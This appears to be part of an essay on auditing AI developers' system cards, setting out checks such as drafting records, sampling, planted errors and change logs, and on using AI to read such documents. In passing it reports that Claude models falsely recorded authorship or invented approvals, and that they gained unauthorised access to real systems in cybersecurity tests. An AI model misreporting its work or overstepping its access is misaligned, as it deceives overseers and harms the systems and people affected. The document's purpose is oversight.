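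The public still can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

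*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, acknowledges that METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident did not include its prompts or code.

### An audit, step by step

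If a developer gave an auditor confidential access to everything behind a 300-page system card with 2,000 statements, the auditor could combine six checks. A limited search found no law that requires the whole procedure, so the last column below gives the nearest existing rule or practice.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Who requires it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a drafting record | Passages nobody reviewed; AI edits after sign-off | False statements that somebody approved; AI text that staff retyped | No rule found, though a record would help a company prove it qualifies for the EU exemption |
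| Link each claim to its evidence | Invented tests, wrong numbers | Omissions; badly designed tests | The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories for samples of test inputs and outputs, for the AI Office only |
| Name a person for each section | Judgements that nobody made | Honest mistakes by that person | No rule found; the European Commission expects one contact for the whole text |
| Trace a sample of claims to raw results | Careless drafting | Rare errors outside the sample | No rule found; Anthropic gives METR access by agreement |
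| Plant errors in a review copy | Inattentive reviewers | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant | No rule found |
| Publish a change log | Silent changes, slow corrections | Errors that nobody has noticed | California, for material changes to a safety framework |

**The drafting record** is a log of which passages a model wrote, from what material, and who checked them. The writing software should produce it automatically, with the time of each edit, and the drafting model must not be able to alter it. Claude models have occasionally tried to record a false author or quoted an approval that nobody gave. The auditor could start with judgements that a model worded and nobody edited, and ask whether anyone thought about them, since a reviewer may have considered a passage and left it unchanged.

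**Linking claims to evidence** works only if the claims are precise. In Samadi's framework, a checkable claim identifies its subject, its scope, the harm in question, the threshold, the evidence and the decision that follows. "The model poses little biological risk" has only a subject and a vague harm. A more precise claim, invented here as an example, might be "In June, the release version helped novices complete this procedure no more often than a web search did (log 412). If it had helped more, we would have delayed release." An auditor can open the log and see whether the test ran, which version it used and what happened.

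Cotra thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. When a claim is that imprecise, the auditor should report that it can't be checked, rather than look for evidence that might support some version of it. Following links from the card to its evidence also won't reveal a bad result that the card omits, so the auditor also has to list every test in the developer's logs and check that each appears in the card or has a reason for its absence.

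A named person for each section gives the auditor somebody to question. The auditor can ask why the risk is "low" and not "very low", what evidence would have changed the rating, and whether the person chose it before reading the model's draft. Someone who can answer probably made the judgement themselves. The name helps little if the company names the same executive for every section.

**Tracing a sample** measures how careful the drafting was. The auditor, not the developer, should choose the statements. If the auditor picks 200 of the 2,000 at random and checks them perfectly, the chance of finding at least one of *D* false statements is about

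1 − 0.9^*D*

If the card contains 60 false statements, the auditor is almost certain to find at least one (99.8%). If it contains six, the chance falls to 47%. Random sampling can therefore expose a badly drafted card, but finding no errors doesn't prove that a card is good. The auditor should also check every statement on which the release decision depends, because an error in one of these is worse than a dozen errors elsewhere. There may be only 50 of them.

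**Planting errors** tests the reviewers. Staff who aren't reviewing the card insert, say, 20 false statements into a review copy. If the reviewers find 14 of them and also find 42 real errors, their catch rate is about 14/20, or 70%, and the estimated number of real errors is

42 ÷ 0.70 = 60

so about 18 are still in the text. This is a rough estimate. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which leaves between about 7 and 45 real errors. More planted errors would narrow the range but take up more of the reviewers' time.

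The planted errors must resemble real ones. In Beck and colleagues' study, people caught swapped digits far more often than errors that required an understanding of the rules, so a developer that plants only typing mistakes will greatly overestimate its reviewers. The developer should also change the scope of one or two promises and delete a few important results to test whether reviewers notice omissions. Software has to keep a list of the planted errors and confirm that none reaches the published card.

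**The change log** shows what changed after publication, and should give the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason. Anthropic already lists corrections to its system cards, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out changes to its safety framework under five headings, including the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological weapons. Samadi notes that Google DeepMind keeps a list of versions of its framework. For larger revisions, METR's May review is a useful model. METR published both the original and the updated versions, with an appendix on the differences, so readers don't have to rely on METR's description of what it changed.

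Most of the procedure depends on the developer's cooperation, but readers can do some of it themselves. They can save each version of a card and compare the versions with ordinary software to look for changes the developer hasn't listed. They can also check whether the public text names anyone who can answer questions.

### Readers and regulators who use AI

A reader facing a 319-page card may well ask a model to read it, as Mowshowitz recommends. Samadi's audit framework illustrates how this can mislead even a careful reader. Samadi started from a "Deep Research dossier", apparently the output of an AI research tool, and then checked it against the original documents. The dossier dated OpenAI's safety framework to 18 September 2025, but the document is dated 15 April 2025. It also treated version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework as central, although version 3.1 was current, so without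 the check Samadi would have audited Google DeepMind against rules it had already replaced.

A developer's own AI-assisted reading can also miss things, with more serious results. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them, and a fourth incident, in August because they were assembling material for METR, which had not yet read anything.

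Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but a search that catches only 60% of incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4 ≈ 0.13). All four also came from tests that the same partner built, so other incidents might look different and be harder to find. Planting more varied examples in the transcripts would have given a better measure of what the search misses.

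Models may also be too lenient toward text that other models wrote. The AdaQE-CG study gives some evidence of this, since its AI judges preferred generated data cards while the students preferred human-written ones. Anthropic's tests for self-preference don't show whether this happens, because they measure only the effect of an author's name.

The effect of a model's bias toward AI-written prose depends on the task. It will hardly matter when a journalist asks the model which page gives the result of a biological test. But if a regulator asks which of two companies makes the more convincing safety argument, the company with the AI-drafted document might have an unfair advantage. Regulators should therefore avoid using AI scores to decide which companies deserve closer scrutiny, at least until someone has tested those scores on documents with known faults.

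Models are more useful for narrow questions with answers that people can verify. A reader could ask a model to list every statement of a risk rating, with the exact words and page number. For the June card, this would have exposed the conflicting ratings of misalignment risk. A reader could also ask for every promise that differs from the previous version, then compare the two passages. A model can do this tedious work easily, and the reader can spot a wrong answer in a minute. The model may still miss an item, so the reader shouldn't treat the list as complete.

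A regulator using a model to read a developer's document would do better to use another developer's model, since models from the same family may miss the same problems. It should also keep the questions it asks the model private and change them between reports, because a developer can easily run a draft through the models its readers use and reword it until the summaries sound reassuring, without stating anything false.
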